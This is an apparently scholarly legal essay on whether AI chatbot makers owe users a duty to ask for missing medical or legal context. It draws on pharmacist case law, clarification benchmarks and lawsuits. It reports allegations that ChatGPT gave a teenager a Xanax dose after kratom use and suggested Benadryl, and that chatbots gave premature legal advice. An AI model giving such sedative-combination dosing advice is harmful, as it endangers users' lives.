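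The Massachusetts court also discussed a Michigan case, *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), in which a pharmacy had advertised that its computer system would detect harmful drug interactions. Because of that advertising, the pharmacy had a duty to use the system carefully. A company that advertises that its chatbot can catch drug interactions could take on a similar duty. A claimant might even argue that asking questions creates such a duty, since a user who has answered five of them may assume that the system has covered everything important. That argument would be new, and it would revive Wal-Mart's objection, because a company whose system asked a few questions would face more liability than one whose system asked none.

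### Rules that require pharmacists to ask

Pharmacists' duties to ask come mainly from regulation. Under the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990, states must require pharmacists to make a reasonable effort to obtain and record facts about Medicaid patients, including significant illnesses, known allergies and a full list of medicines. Pharmacists must also offer counseling, and most states have extended the counseling rules to other patients.

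Such a rule, like the British guidance on online pharmacies, can support a patient's negligence claim but does not settle it. In the OsmoPrep case, according to Case Clips, the Indiana appeals court said that the state's pharmacy statutes and regulations describe part of a pharmacist's duty of care but do not create it on their own. The rules also bind pharmacists, not software companies, but they are a better starting point than Happel for arguing that a chatbot should ask about allergies.

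### What clinicians have to ask

Courts have limited pharmacists' duties partly because they expect the prescribing doctor to know the patient. In one Illinois case discussed in Happel, the judges said they could not reasonably expect a pharmacist to know a patient's medical history. A doctor is supposed to have taken that history before choosing the drug.

Clinicians routinely perform medication reconciliation, in which they list everything a patient takes and compare it with what they plan to prescribe. According to Etkin and Joralemon, a safety goal of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires clinicians to ask about every substance a patient takes, including supplements and herbal remedies. That would cover a drug the patient is already taking on a chatbot's advice, but it can miss a drug they are only considering, a treatment they have stopped because of a chatbot,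 or a diagnosis a chatbot has led them to believe.

Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask about patients' chatbot use too. They recommend a short intake question on whether the patient has asked a chatbot about medicines or symptoms. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which about a fifth had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medications because of it. Doctors seldom hear about this. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% said no patient had ever disclosed using AI, while 30% believed most of their patients used it.

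This is a prediction about where the law is going. If few doctors ask about chatbots, a patient will struggle to prove that a careful doctor would have asked, though that could change quickly if hospitals put the question on their forms. The duty is easier to establish once the patient has mentioned a chatbot's advice, because the clinician then knows the relevant fact, as the pharmacist in Happel did. Meghan O'Connor, a health lawyer, says in MedCity News' *What Happens When Patients Trust AI Over Their Doctor* that a clinician who hears about inaccurate chatbot advice and fails to correct it could face a malpractice claim.

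### Patients who withhold facts

A patient who lies in answer to a direct question usually bears much of the blame. In *Rochester v. Katalan* (1974), a man obtained methadone at a Delaware hospital by falsely claiming to be a heroin addict, and he died after taking it. The state's supreme court allowed no damages for his death. At the time, Delaware barred any claimant who was at fault from recovering damages. Under the comparative fault rules that most states now use, a jury might reduce the award rather than deny it.

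Courts are more lenient toward a patient whom nobody asked. In *Mackey v. Greenview Hospital* (1979), which involved a surgical patient with a history of heart trouble, a Kentucky appeals court held that patients must take reasonable care to answer a doctor's questions accurately but do not normally have to volunteer their history. The exception is a patient who knows that the doctor has missed something and that the omission is dangerous. Most people who leave a fact out of a chatbot prompt do not know that it matters, so they would probably fall outside that exception.

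The Indiana Supreme Court took a similar approach in McLaughlin. It listed "any representations made by the customer" among the factors in whether a pharmacist took due care, and said customers remain responsible for their own safety. A pharmacist who asked about early refills and heard a believable story about a trip would have a better defense than one who never asked, though the same story would be much less convincing at the twenty-fourth refill.

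### Sam Nelson's death

Sam Nelson was a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced. Just after midnight on May 31, 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had taken 15 grams of kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and asked whether Xanax would relieve his nausea. According to a 2026 essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review Online*, ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous, then recommended a small dose of Xanax if the symptoms felt intense and offered further help. Nelson died within hours. He had kratom and Xanax in his system, and his blood alcohol was 0.125%, about one and a half times the usual US limit for driving.

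Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on May 12, 2026. In their complaint, they call the chatbot an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach" and allege that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. The family's lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT volunteered the dose, missed signs that Nelson was dying and never told him to get medical help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports a further allegation that ChatGPT suggested adding Benadryl, which is also a sedative.

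One of the lawyers says in the same press release that ChatGPT did not give "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". The essay says ChatGPT did warn of danger, so both accounts can be true only if that warning did not mention death. The exact wording could affect how a jury divides the fault, and the chat logs should show what it was. Turner-Scott has reviewed forty hours of them, covering eighteen months.

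OpenAI called Nelson's death "heartbreaking" in a statement to CBS News, quoted in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. The company said that he had used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that it had continued to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI did not address in the statement whether the advice was wrong. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that a group of suits by bereaved families were still undecided. No ruling on the Nelson family's allegations had been reported by then.

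The complaint mainly concerns facts that ChatGPT had. Nelson had told it how much kratom he had taken, that he felt sick, and which drug he was considering adding. A toxicologist who reviewed the exchange said he would never recommend any dose of another sedating drug to someone using kratom. If he is right, ChatGPT could have given a safe answer without asking for more information. The family's position is then much like Happel's, except that no doctor had prescribed the drug.

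Nelson's drinking that night may have been missing context. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports that he had asked about combining drugs and alcohol in earlier months. If he did not mention drinking that night, a question about it could have revealed a more urgent danger and a reason to send him to an emergency room. The family could add this argument to their case without depending on it.

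What the chatbot did not ask may matter more in a newer suit. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Before reducing such a drug, a doctor would normally ask about past seizures and why the patient wanted to stop. How closely her case resembles Nelson's depends on how much of this she had already told ChatGPT.

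### An AI duty built from pharmacist law

The Chicago essay uses Nelson's case to argue that courts could base the duties of AI companies on pharmacist law. It finds in the pharmacist cases a harm reduction approach, which accepts that some people will use drugs and tries to make that use safer. It draws a duty to warn based on facts already known from Happel, a duty to notice a worsening pattern from Hooks, and a duty to give complete information once the adviser has started to give any from Cottam. The essay also argues that giving a warning is even less of a burden for a chatbot than the phone call was in Happel.

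The essay argues that chatbots should refuse narrowly, for example by declining to give a dose for a dangerous combination while still explaining the risk. It opposes blanket refusals because they may send people to worse sources, though it acknowledges that no published study has measured where users go after a chatbot refuses. The reply it proposes for Nelson would have withheld the dose, explained that his nausea might itself be a sign of danger, and given him the number for poison control, but it includes no questions about alcohol or anything else.

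The argument works well for Nelson's kratom use, which he had disclosed. It is weaker as a general account of pharmacist law, because most courts still hold that pharmacies have no general duty to warn about side effects. The Massachusetts court also noted the concern that patients who get too many warnings may stop taking drugs they need. The Pennsylvania court let the medical community decide how vigilant its members should be, but chatbots have no comparable profession to set a standard.

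Courts excused pharmacists from learning a customer's history because a doctor had already done so. That reason does not apply when someone consults a chatbot without seeing a doctor, which favors a stronger duty to ask. The chatbot does not necessarily take on a doctor's duties, but a claimant can fairly argue that its duty should be broader than a pharmacist's.

### Does a stored conversation count as knowledge?

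ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations if the user allows it. Hooks gives a claimant some support for treating those conversations as known facts, since the court relied on the pharmacist's easy access to McLaughlin's history. The comparison is strongest when the software has brought an old message into the current conversation, much as the store's computer put the refill record on the pharmacist's screen. It is weaker when the message is stored but unread on a company's server, and Illinois courts, which emphasize actual knowledge, might well treat that message as unknown.

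Retrieved messages can also mislead. Someone who asked about alcohol in March may have been asking for a friend, and even if they weren't, they may not be drunk in May. But an old message can show that a risk is likely. The Massachusetts court cited *Hand v. Krakowski* (1982), a New York case in which a pharmacist knew that a customer was an alcoholic and supplied her with a drug that interacts with alcohol. The New York court held that the pharmacist could be negligent for not warning her, even without knowing what she had drunk that day. If ChatGPT had access to Nelson's earlier questions, they might similarly have called for a warning about alcohol.

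They would also have been a good reason to ask whether he had been drinking. The missing limit in Riff and the rapid refills in Hooks also gave the pharmacists something specific to check. Such a duty would apply to a chatbot that had seen signs of heavy drinking, but not to one answering a stranger's first question.

### Asking without surveillance

The essay says that the duties it proposes come from information a system already has and do not require surveillance. It also says companies should keep only what they need for immediate safety. This is hard to reconcile with its use of Hooks. It criticizes ChatGPT for failing to respond to eighteen months of escalating risk, but a system that deleted each conversation could not have detected that pattern. The essay says systems should look for patterns within conversations, which would miss much of what makes Nelson's history alarming.

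A duty to ask conflicts less with privacy than a duty to remember does. A user who is asked about alcohol can see the question and decline to answer, and the system can use the answer without storing it. A chatbot that keeps no history also has more need to ask. Etkin and Joralemon, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, similarly want developers to study risks in aggregate instead of following individuals, but still to distinguish users who seek safety from those who seek help with a crime. When a prompt is ambiguous, asking about its purpose may be the least intrusive way to make that distinction.

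Questions can still put people off, particularly questions about illegal drugs. Users may worry about who will read their answers. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors had reviewed millions of private conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A company could reduce the worry by explaining why it is asking and deleting the answer afterward. But deletion would also destroy evidence like the conversations that Nelson's parents have and the doctors in the bromide case lacked.

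## Can current AI systems tell what is missing, and does asking help?

A duty to ask for missing context makes sense only if AI systems can carry it out. A claimant who says that a chatbot should have asked will want to show that a well-designed system would have noticed the gap, asked a useful question, and given better advice after hearing the answer. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly in medicine. Models can often detect that information is missing, but they are much worse at identifying what it is. Their answers improve a great deal when a simulated patient supplies the missing facts, but there is much less evidence that real users end up safer.

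### Measuring a missing fact

Testing whether a chatbot asks enough questions is hard because one that asks nothing may still guess right. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier medical test in which a mid-sized model got roughly 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. The paper's own test, MT-InfoSeek, therefore gives separate scores for the facts a model collects and the answer it gives.

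MT-InfoSeek consists mostly of puzzles with a known number of missing facts, called k. Suppose a model has to identify an animal and knows only that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. It may ask whether the animal has gills, lays eggs or has feathers. Only the shark has gills and only the penguin has feathers, but the model also needs the question about eggs to tell the turtle from the dolphin. No two of these questions are enough in every case, so k is 3. A model that asks about gills first may need only one question, since an animal with gills has to be the shark.

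A model has asked enough when the facts it has gathered leave only one possible answer. Huang and colleagues also reuse each puzzle with different hidden answers, so a model that always guesses the most likely animal will fail most of the time. The full set has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In a medical example on their project page, a 35-year-old has pain in an upper limb. The model asks where the pain is worst (the hand), whether the fingers change color in the cold (no), and whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends (yes). It then diagnoses trigger finger.

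The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. On logic problems with missing facts, they answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they undercounted more than four times as often as they overcounted. They were even worse at identifying the facts, and no model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little.

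When the models could ask questions one at a time about logic problems, they often stopped before they had enough information to answer. They solved the same problems when given all the missing values, so their weakness was in seeking facts rather than reasoning from them.

The 0.6% figure probably makes models look better at noticing missing information than they are in ordinary use. A model asked how many facts are missing will look for gaps, but users don't normally ask that. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to infer a person's goals from incomplete and conflicting information. They rarely asked questions unprompted, and when unsure they commonly added extra goals to their answers. Asking questions helped significantly under some conditions, but the results did not show that it always helps.

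Some of the MT-InfoSeek results are more encouraging. A poor first question seldom ruined a conversation if the second one was useful. Models also tended to learn more when they chose each question after reading the previous answer than when they sent all their questions at once. That supports the Arizona Medical Board's complaint about fixed forms.

The order of the questions mattered too. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every fact they needed. In the medical problems, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. A list of required topics, like the eight in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, doesn't account for order.

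### What newer models do

In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues at the financial technology firm TIFIN tested models from autumn 2026 on questions about Indian mutual funds. In one example, a user asks for a particular fund's returns. Over three years, the fund returned 14.72% a year to people who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought it through a distributor. Both figures are correct, but the user has not said which version they own.

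The models differed widely. In one experiment, a lookup tool returned a single, ambiguously labeled figure that was not the one the user wanted. Seven of the eight models gave wrong answers between 69% and 90% of the time. The eighth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong 30% of the time (38 of 126 answers) and mostly flagged the problem or asked the user. In another experiment, eleven models had the figures for both versions of a fund. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 consistently told the user what the question had left open. Five others, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, gave nearly all the answers that picked one reading without telling the user.

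A third experiment concerned the tax on selling an investment, which depends on facts such as whether the investor lives in India. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the decisive fact without being told to and were right in all 20 runs. When the researchers removed residency from the investor's profile, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed in all 20 runs that the investor lived in India and never mentioned that the information was missing. They had chosen that model because it failed in earlier trials, so its score is weak evidence about models in general.

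These results make it harder for a company to argue that no model could have noticed a missing fact, since a competitor's model may routinely notice it. They are weaker evidence about health advice, because the test covered only one type of financial product, and in the tax experiment the better models found the fact in a database instead of asking a person for it.

Telling a model to check for missing information can make it ask too often. Yadav and colleagues instructed a small open-weight model to compare its data with the question before answering. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but its questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. It also asked in 21 of 53 cases where the data already contained everything it needed.

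*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports a similar problem. The prompted models either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper instead proposes training models with two rewards. One scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other trains the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. A deployer that can only write instructions for someone else's model cannot use this method.

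### How HealthBench scores context seeking

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, contains 5,000 conversations annotated by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes its seven themes, which include emergency referrals and context seeking. The context-seeking theme tests whether a model can detect that important clinical details are missing and ask for them. A reply that offers only general information, even if accurate, would not show this ability.

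*Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests questioning more directly, using 1,498 of the context-seeking conversations. Each conversation comes with a list of about five questions that a good reply would ask, weighted by importance. A model's score is the weighted share of those questions that it asks. For example, if the questions have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a model that asks only the first and third scores 70%. Another AI model decides whether the model's questions match those on the list.

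When the models could choose how many questions to ask, a version of Claude Haiku asked about seven and scored 52%, and a version of Claude Sonnet asked about ten and scored 59%. With twenty questions each, they scored 63% and 64%. Scores rose to 70–72% when the models could also use a knowledge graph, a database of how medical concepts relate to each other. Adding examples of difficult cases raised scores to 73–77%.

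The scoring does not penalize irrelevant questions, so it favors a system that asks far more than most users would tolerate. Even so, the models missed a good deal. One parent asked how often to vaccinate a newborn to follow the recommended schedule. The most useful question was which country the family lived in, but on its first attempt the model asked about health factors and side effects. A system that takes a history by looking for symptoms can easily overlook a fact like that.

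### A question layer in front of five models

Noticing a gap is useful only if filling it improves the answer. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, tested whether it does by placing a separate program between the user and the chatbot. The program uses a knowledge graph of diseases and their symptoms to list the diagnoses that fit the user's message. It then asks about a symptom that would help distinguish them and eliminates those the answer rules out. After at most five questions, it passes the original message and the information it has gathered to the chatbot.

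The study tested this with 1,034 simulated patients and five models. It counted an answer as exact if the model's first choice was the patient's recorded diagnosis, and also checked whether the answer fell in the right group of related diagnoses.

| Model | Exact, answering at once | Exact, with question layer | Right group, answering at once | Right group, with question layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
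| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 62.1% | 27.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 70.1% | 36.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 57.7% | 28.6% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.0% | 71.1% | 45.9% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 68.8% | 38.9% | 79.3% |

All five models improved by a wide margin with the layer, and they then put the diagnosis in the right group about equally often. Their accuracy on the exact diagnosis still differed by up to 13 percentage points. Having the model rephrase the user's message before answering helped little, because rewording cannot recover a fact the user never stated.

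The test favored the method in several ways. Abbasian and colleagues built cases in which the withheld facts were decisive and the model could get them only by asking. The simulated patients always answered correctly with a yes or no, whereas one wrong answer from a real patient could rule out the right diagnosis. The study also compared the method with models that answered at once, so it does not show that a separate layer works better than letting the model ask its own questions.

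The very low scores without the layer exaggerate how poor the models' advice would be. Three respiratory illnesses made up about two thirds of the cases, and always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, well above any of the models answering immediately. Those models usually identified the right broad category of illness, which may be enough to decide whether someone should see a doctor.

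The similar results across models are also less surprising than they look, because the layer had already eliminated most of the alternatives before the chatbot received a case. The chatbot had little left to do beyond checking, ranking and presenting the result. Such a layer is still useful to a deployer, which could add it without retraining the model. The later discussion of incentives covers which company should have to build it.

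In a second task, the models judged whether a food was safe for someone with a particular health condition. The layer improved all five models' accuracy, but by less than in the first task, and it sometimes made dangerous errors more common. Of 186 unsafe foods, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 42 without the layer and 6 with it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly approved 5 without it and 26 with it. Even without the layer, the models had the patient's condition in their prompts, so this task is better evidence about the layer's medical knowledge than about the value of asking.

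### Whether people answer

Unlike simulated patients, real people can get impatient or overlook a question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of studies in which Google tested real people's reactions. In the largest, 130 US adults discussed their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. One was an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was the Wayfinding AI, a version that Google had trained to seek context. The Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version.

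Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and its questions more relevant. Conversations with it about the cause of a symptom averaged about five turns, compared with just over three for the other chatbot. But participants showed no clear preference for using it in the future. The study measured people's opinions, and a chatbot can seem attentive while giving bad advice. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, which may explain part of the difference.

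Where a chatbot places its questions may greatly affect whether users answer them. In one of Google's earlier, smaller studies, a prototype put its questions inside or after long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. Some had not noticed the questions or did not think they mattered, and one described them as "rhetorical". In another study, a prototype asked questions for several turns before answering. All ten participants replied, and eight preferred it to a version that answered first. This could affect how a jury divides fault. A company that blames a user for ignoring a question would have a better case if the chatbot had waited for the reply than if the question had appeared at the bottom of a long answer.

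A larger trial at Oxford tested whether LLMs helped people make better medical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and decided what might be wrong and whether to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, when all three models were already old.

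When given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of this loss came from missing context. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The participants left out facts even though they had all of them in front of them. A real patient, who has to decide which sensations are worth mentioning, might leave out more.

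But missing context explains only part of the result. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. Better questions could help a chatbot suggest the right condition, but many participants left it out of their answers even when the chatbot had mentioned it. That would help a defendant argue that the chatbot's failure to ask did not cause the harm.

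The trial also casts doubt on studies like that of Abbasian and colleagues. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the models scored better, and the results were only weakly related to those with real people. The trial did not compare chatbots that ask for missing context with chatbots that don't, so it cannot show how much asking would have helped. A trial that made this comparison, with current models and real patients, would be the most useful evidence for a court.

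Some missing facts are also hard for the user to supply. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) observed 73 skin cancer patients practicing wound care with a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed a response, 42% depended on something beyond the written procedure, such as what the patient was holding or had already done. One patient asked, "Is this the tape?" Asking the patient the same question would have been useless, but the assistant could have described the tape.

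The researchers later gave the patients' questions to seven AI models that could not see the patient. The average error rate was 68%, falling to 55% when the models also had the full procedure and a clinical handout. But with the full procedure, six of the seven models more often moved on to a later step before anyone had confirmed that the current one was finished. Instructions to avoid such errors reduced but did not eliminate them. More medical information can therefore make a model's answers more confident about a patient's situation even when none of that information is about the patient.

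### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, could tell how urgently people needed care. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race and gender to obtain 960 responses. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that the service rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

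That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about more obvious emergencies, such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction.

ChatGPT Health could not ask for missing context in this test. It was instructed to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room), even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

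Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that no competent clinician works this way. They tested five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when the messages resembled what a patient might type.

They then used the asthma case to test one feature of the exam format at a time. Requiring models to answer with a letter had by far the largest effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Lifting the ban on clarifying questions had no comparable effect.

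The reply does not show that ChatGPT Health would have done better if it could have asked questions. All its tests used single messages, so no model received an answer to a question, and ChatGPT Health itself could not be tested because it was unavailable in Australia. The original prompts also affected models differently. With those prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma cases and 9 of 16 diabetic cases.

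As with the question about Paxlovid and verapamil, the asthma result looks more like poor judgment about known facts than an effect of missing context. In half of the asthma prompts, ChatGPT Health had the patient's oxygen level, breathing test results and other measurements, and it still underrated 13 of 16.

Missing facts had a much clearer effect on mild conditions. When patients could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health said so in 66% of responses when it had test results and other measurements, but in only 5% when it didn't. In nearly all the rest, it sent them to a doctor. Recommending too much care is a sensible way to handle uncertainty if the system cannot ask, but it takes time and money that a couple of questions might sometimes save.

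### Lawyers review chatbot advice

Lawyers have also complained about questions that chatbots fail to ask. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turned the facts of 65 US court cases in which someone without a license had given legal advice into conversations, each with three requests for help, and tried them on 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. By the study's measure, 58% of the 26,910 responses contained legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Newer models gave such advice more often.

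Four lawyers, two in personal injury, one in foreclosure and one in immigration, then reviewed ten conversations each. In all three fields, they found that chatbots had not asked for facts needed for a sound legal analysis. For example, chatbots did not ask car accident victims about neurological injuries. One lawyer explained that clients "just focus on broken bones" or whatever seems most serious to them. A victim who doesn't know that headaches or memory problems matter could settle a claim for too little.

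The foreclosure lawyer found a similar fault in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. When users wanted to stop the forced sale of their home, the chatbots suggested legal steps such as filing for bankruptcy. The lawyer would first have found out about the owner's finances and whether a delay could help, for instance by giving the owner time to sell the house for a higher price. The users' question was clear, but the chatbots had too little information about their situation to tell whether it was the right question.

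Forty conversations are a small sample, and the reviewers did not compare the chatbots with lawyers handling the same requests. The researchers also wrote the users' messages in advance, so if a chatbot asked a question in its first reply, the user's next message would not have responded to it. The test therefore could not show how well the models use the answers to their questions. It provides better evidence that they often give advice too early.

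The immigration lawyer also criticized a chatbot for asking too much. It had offered to fill out a form and asked for details such as whether the user had overstayed a visa, been arrested or been removed from the country. A lawyer might need the same facts but has to keep them confidential, and legal privilege generally protects what a client says when seeking advice. Chatbot companies do not have those obligations, and their records could help the authorities find someone they want to deport. This problem came up in only one of the reviewed conversations, but a text search found six other models that directly asked whether the user or a relative had been deported before.

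Asking fifteen questions may be no safer than asking none if the answers can be used against the user. In that case, a chatbot could explain why a past deportation matters and suggest discussing it with a lawyer, without asking the user to disclose one in the chat.

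## When should an AI system be expected to ask before it answers?

Doctors and pharmacists owe their patients a duty of care because of their professional relationship. A company that runs a chatbot usually has no such relationship with its users, so an injured user has to find another basis for a duty. US law provides one when a company chose to help and did it badly. That duty requires only reasonable care, so whether the system should have asked a particular question depends on how much harm the answer would probably have prevented and how burdensome asking would have been.

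### Helping can create a duty

US law generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts to help must do it carefully. Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, applies to anyone who undertakes services that they should recognize as necessary for another person's protection. Under this rule, as set out in the Kansas decision *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream Dairy Store*, the helper is liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk of that harm or if the other person suffered it by relying on the help. The rule covers unpaid help, so it could apply to a free chatbot.

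An undertaking can include a duty to gather information. In *Sall v. T's, Inc* (2006), the Kansas Supreme Court held that a golf course had taken on a duty to monitor the weather and call players in when its manager thought it prudent. The court did not decide whether the course had been careless in doing so. A chatbot company could argue that its case is different because it undertook only to answer questions.

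That argument has some force because courts limit an undertaking to what the defendant actually did. In *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son not to allow alcohol at a party in their home but did nothing to enforce this, and a teenage guest died. The Illinois Supreme Court found no voluntary undertaking. OpenAI's statement that it was working to make ChatGPT ask for missing context probably wouldn't create a duty by itself either. A company that advertises a working feature is more exposed to liability, as the pharmacy in *Baker* was when it promoted its system for detecting drug interactions.

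In *Defensive AI*, Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, applies section 323 to chatbots. He imagines a woman with persistent headaches, poor peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss, which together suggest a pituitary tumor. A chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens cause eye strain, so she puts off seeing a doctor. She would have been more likely to go if it had said nothing. Gringras compares this to *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which a department store moved a sick woman to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store did not owe her medical care, but moving her kept passersby from seeing that she needed an ambulance.

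His example concerns facts the woman disclosed. If she had mentioned only the headaches, the same argument would apply to a chatbot that reassured her without asking about her vision or weight. The argument from reliance is harder to adapt. Gringras cites *Florence v. Goldberg* (1978), in which New York City was liable after a school crossing guard failed to appear, because parents had come to depend on the guard. Users cannot depend in the same way on questions a chatbot has never asked, though they may assume its answer is complete.

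A claimant may not need section 323. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*, an article for California trial lawyers, quotes an older case under which anyone who begins a course of conduct affecting others is liable for "negligent acts or omissions". A driver who forgets to brake is still acting, because driving is an act. Likewise, a chatbot that recommends a dose without asking about other medicines has acted by recommending it, and has not merely failed to help.

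### Assumed responsibility in English law

English courts consider whether a defendant assumed responsibility for the claimant, and which risks that responsibility covered. Wong, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that a company can owe a duty of care for its chatbot's careless statements. He relies on two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions that set out six questions for negligence claims, and he expects the question about the scope of the duty to be the hardest.

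In one of those decisions, *Khan v Meadows*, a woman consulted a doctor to find out whether she carried the hemophilia gene, and the doctor negligently led her to believe that she did not. She later had a son with both hemophilia and autism. She recovered the costs of the hemophilia but not those of the autism, because she had consulted the doctor only about hemophilia. Similarly, if a user asks whether ibuprofen would help a sore knee, the company might have to guard against the dangers of ibuprofen, but not check for unrelated illnesses.

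Marketing can widen the duty. Wong suggests that a company that sells an "intelligent assistant" may have promised a service comparable to a human secretary's. That promise would not help most injured patients, since a secretary might ask which airport you prefer but not which medicines you take. A company that advertises health advice has promised more. Wong doubts that a general disclaimer would remove the duty entirely, but he also doubts that a user could create a duty by manipulating a chatbot into giving legal or medical advice.

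The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding, government-backed statement from July 2026, takes a more cautious view. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement says that a chatbot's developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to users. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority is more likely to be responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal awarded a customer about 650 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information. A user who complains that a system never asked for missing context could avoid part of this difficulty by suing over careless design instead of a false statement.

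The statement also suggests that developers who issue updates to fix known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty. That could discourage a company from teaching its system to ask, a concern similar to Wal-Mart's objection in *Happel*. A&O Shearman expects the effect to be small, because a company that withholds a fix risks causing more injuries and breaching any duty it already has.

### Books and search engines

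A chatbot company can argue that it is more like a publisher, which does not have to question its readers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court upheld judgment for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, finding that publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of their books unless they take one on. Such a duty could make publishers reluctant to print useful information, and they could not ask every reader about their health.

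Gringras replies that the publisher in *Winter* had neither written nor edited the book, while an AI company's system generates the answer. He similarly distinguishes a search engine that returns links to medical websites from a chatbot that writes a personal assessment addressed to "you". Whether the information itself counts as a product is a separate question.

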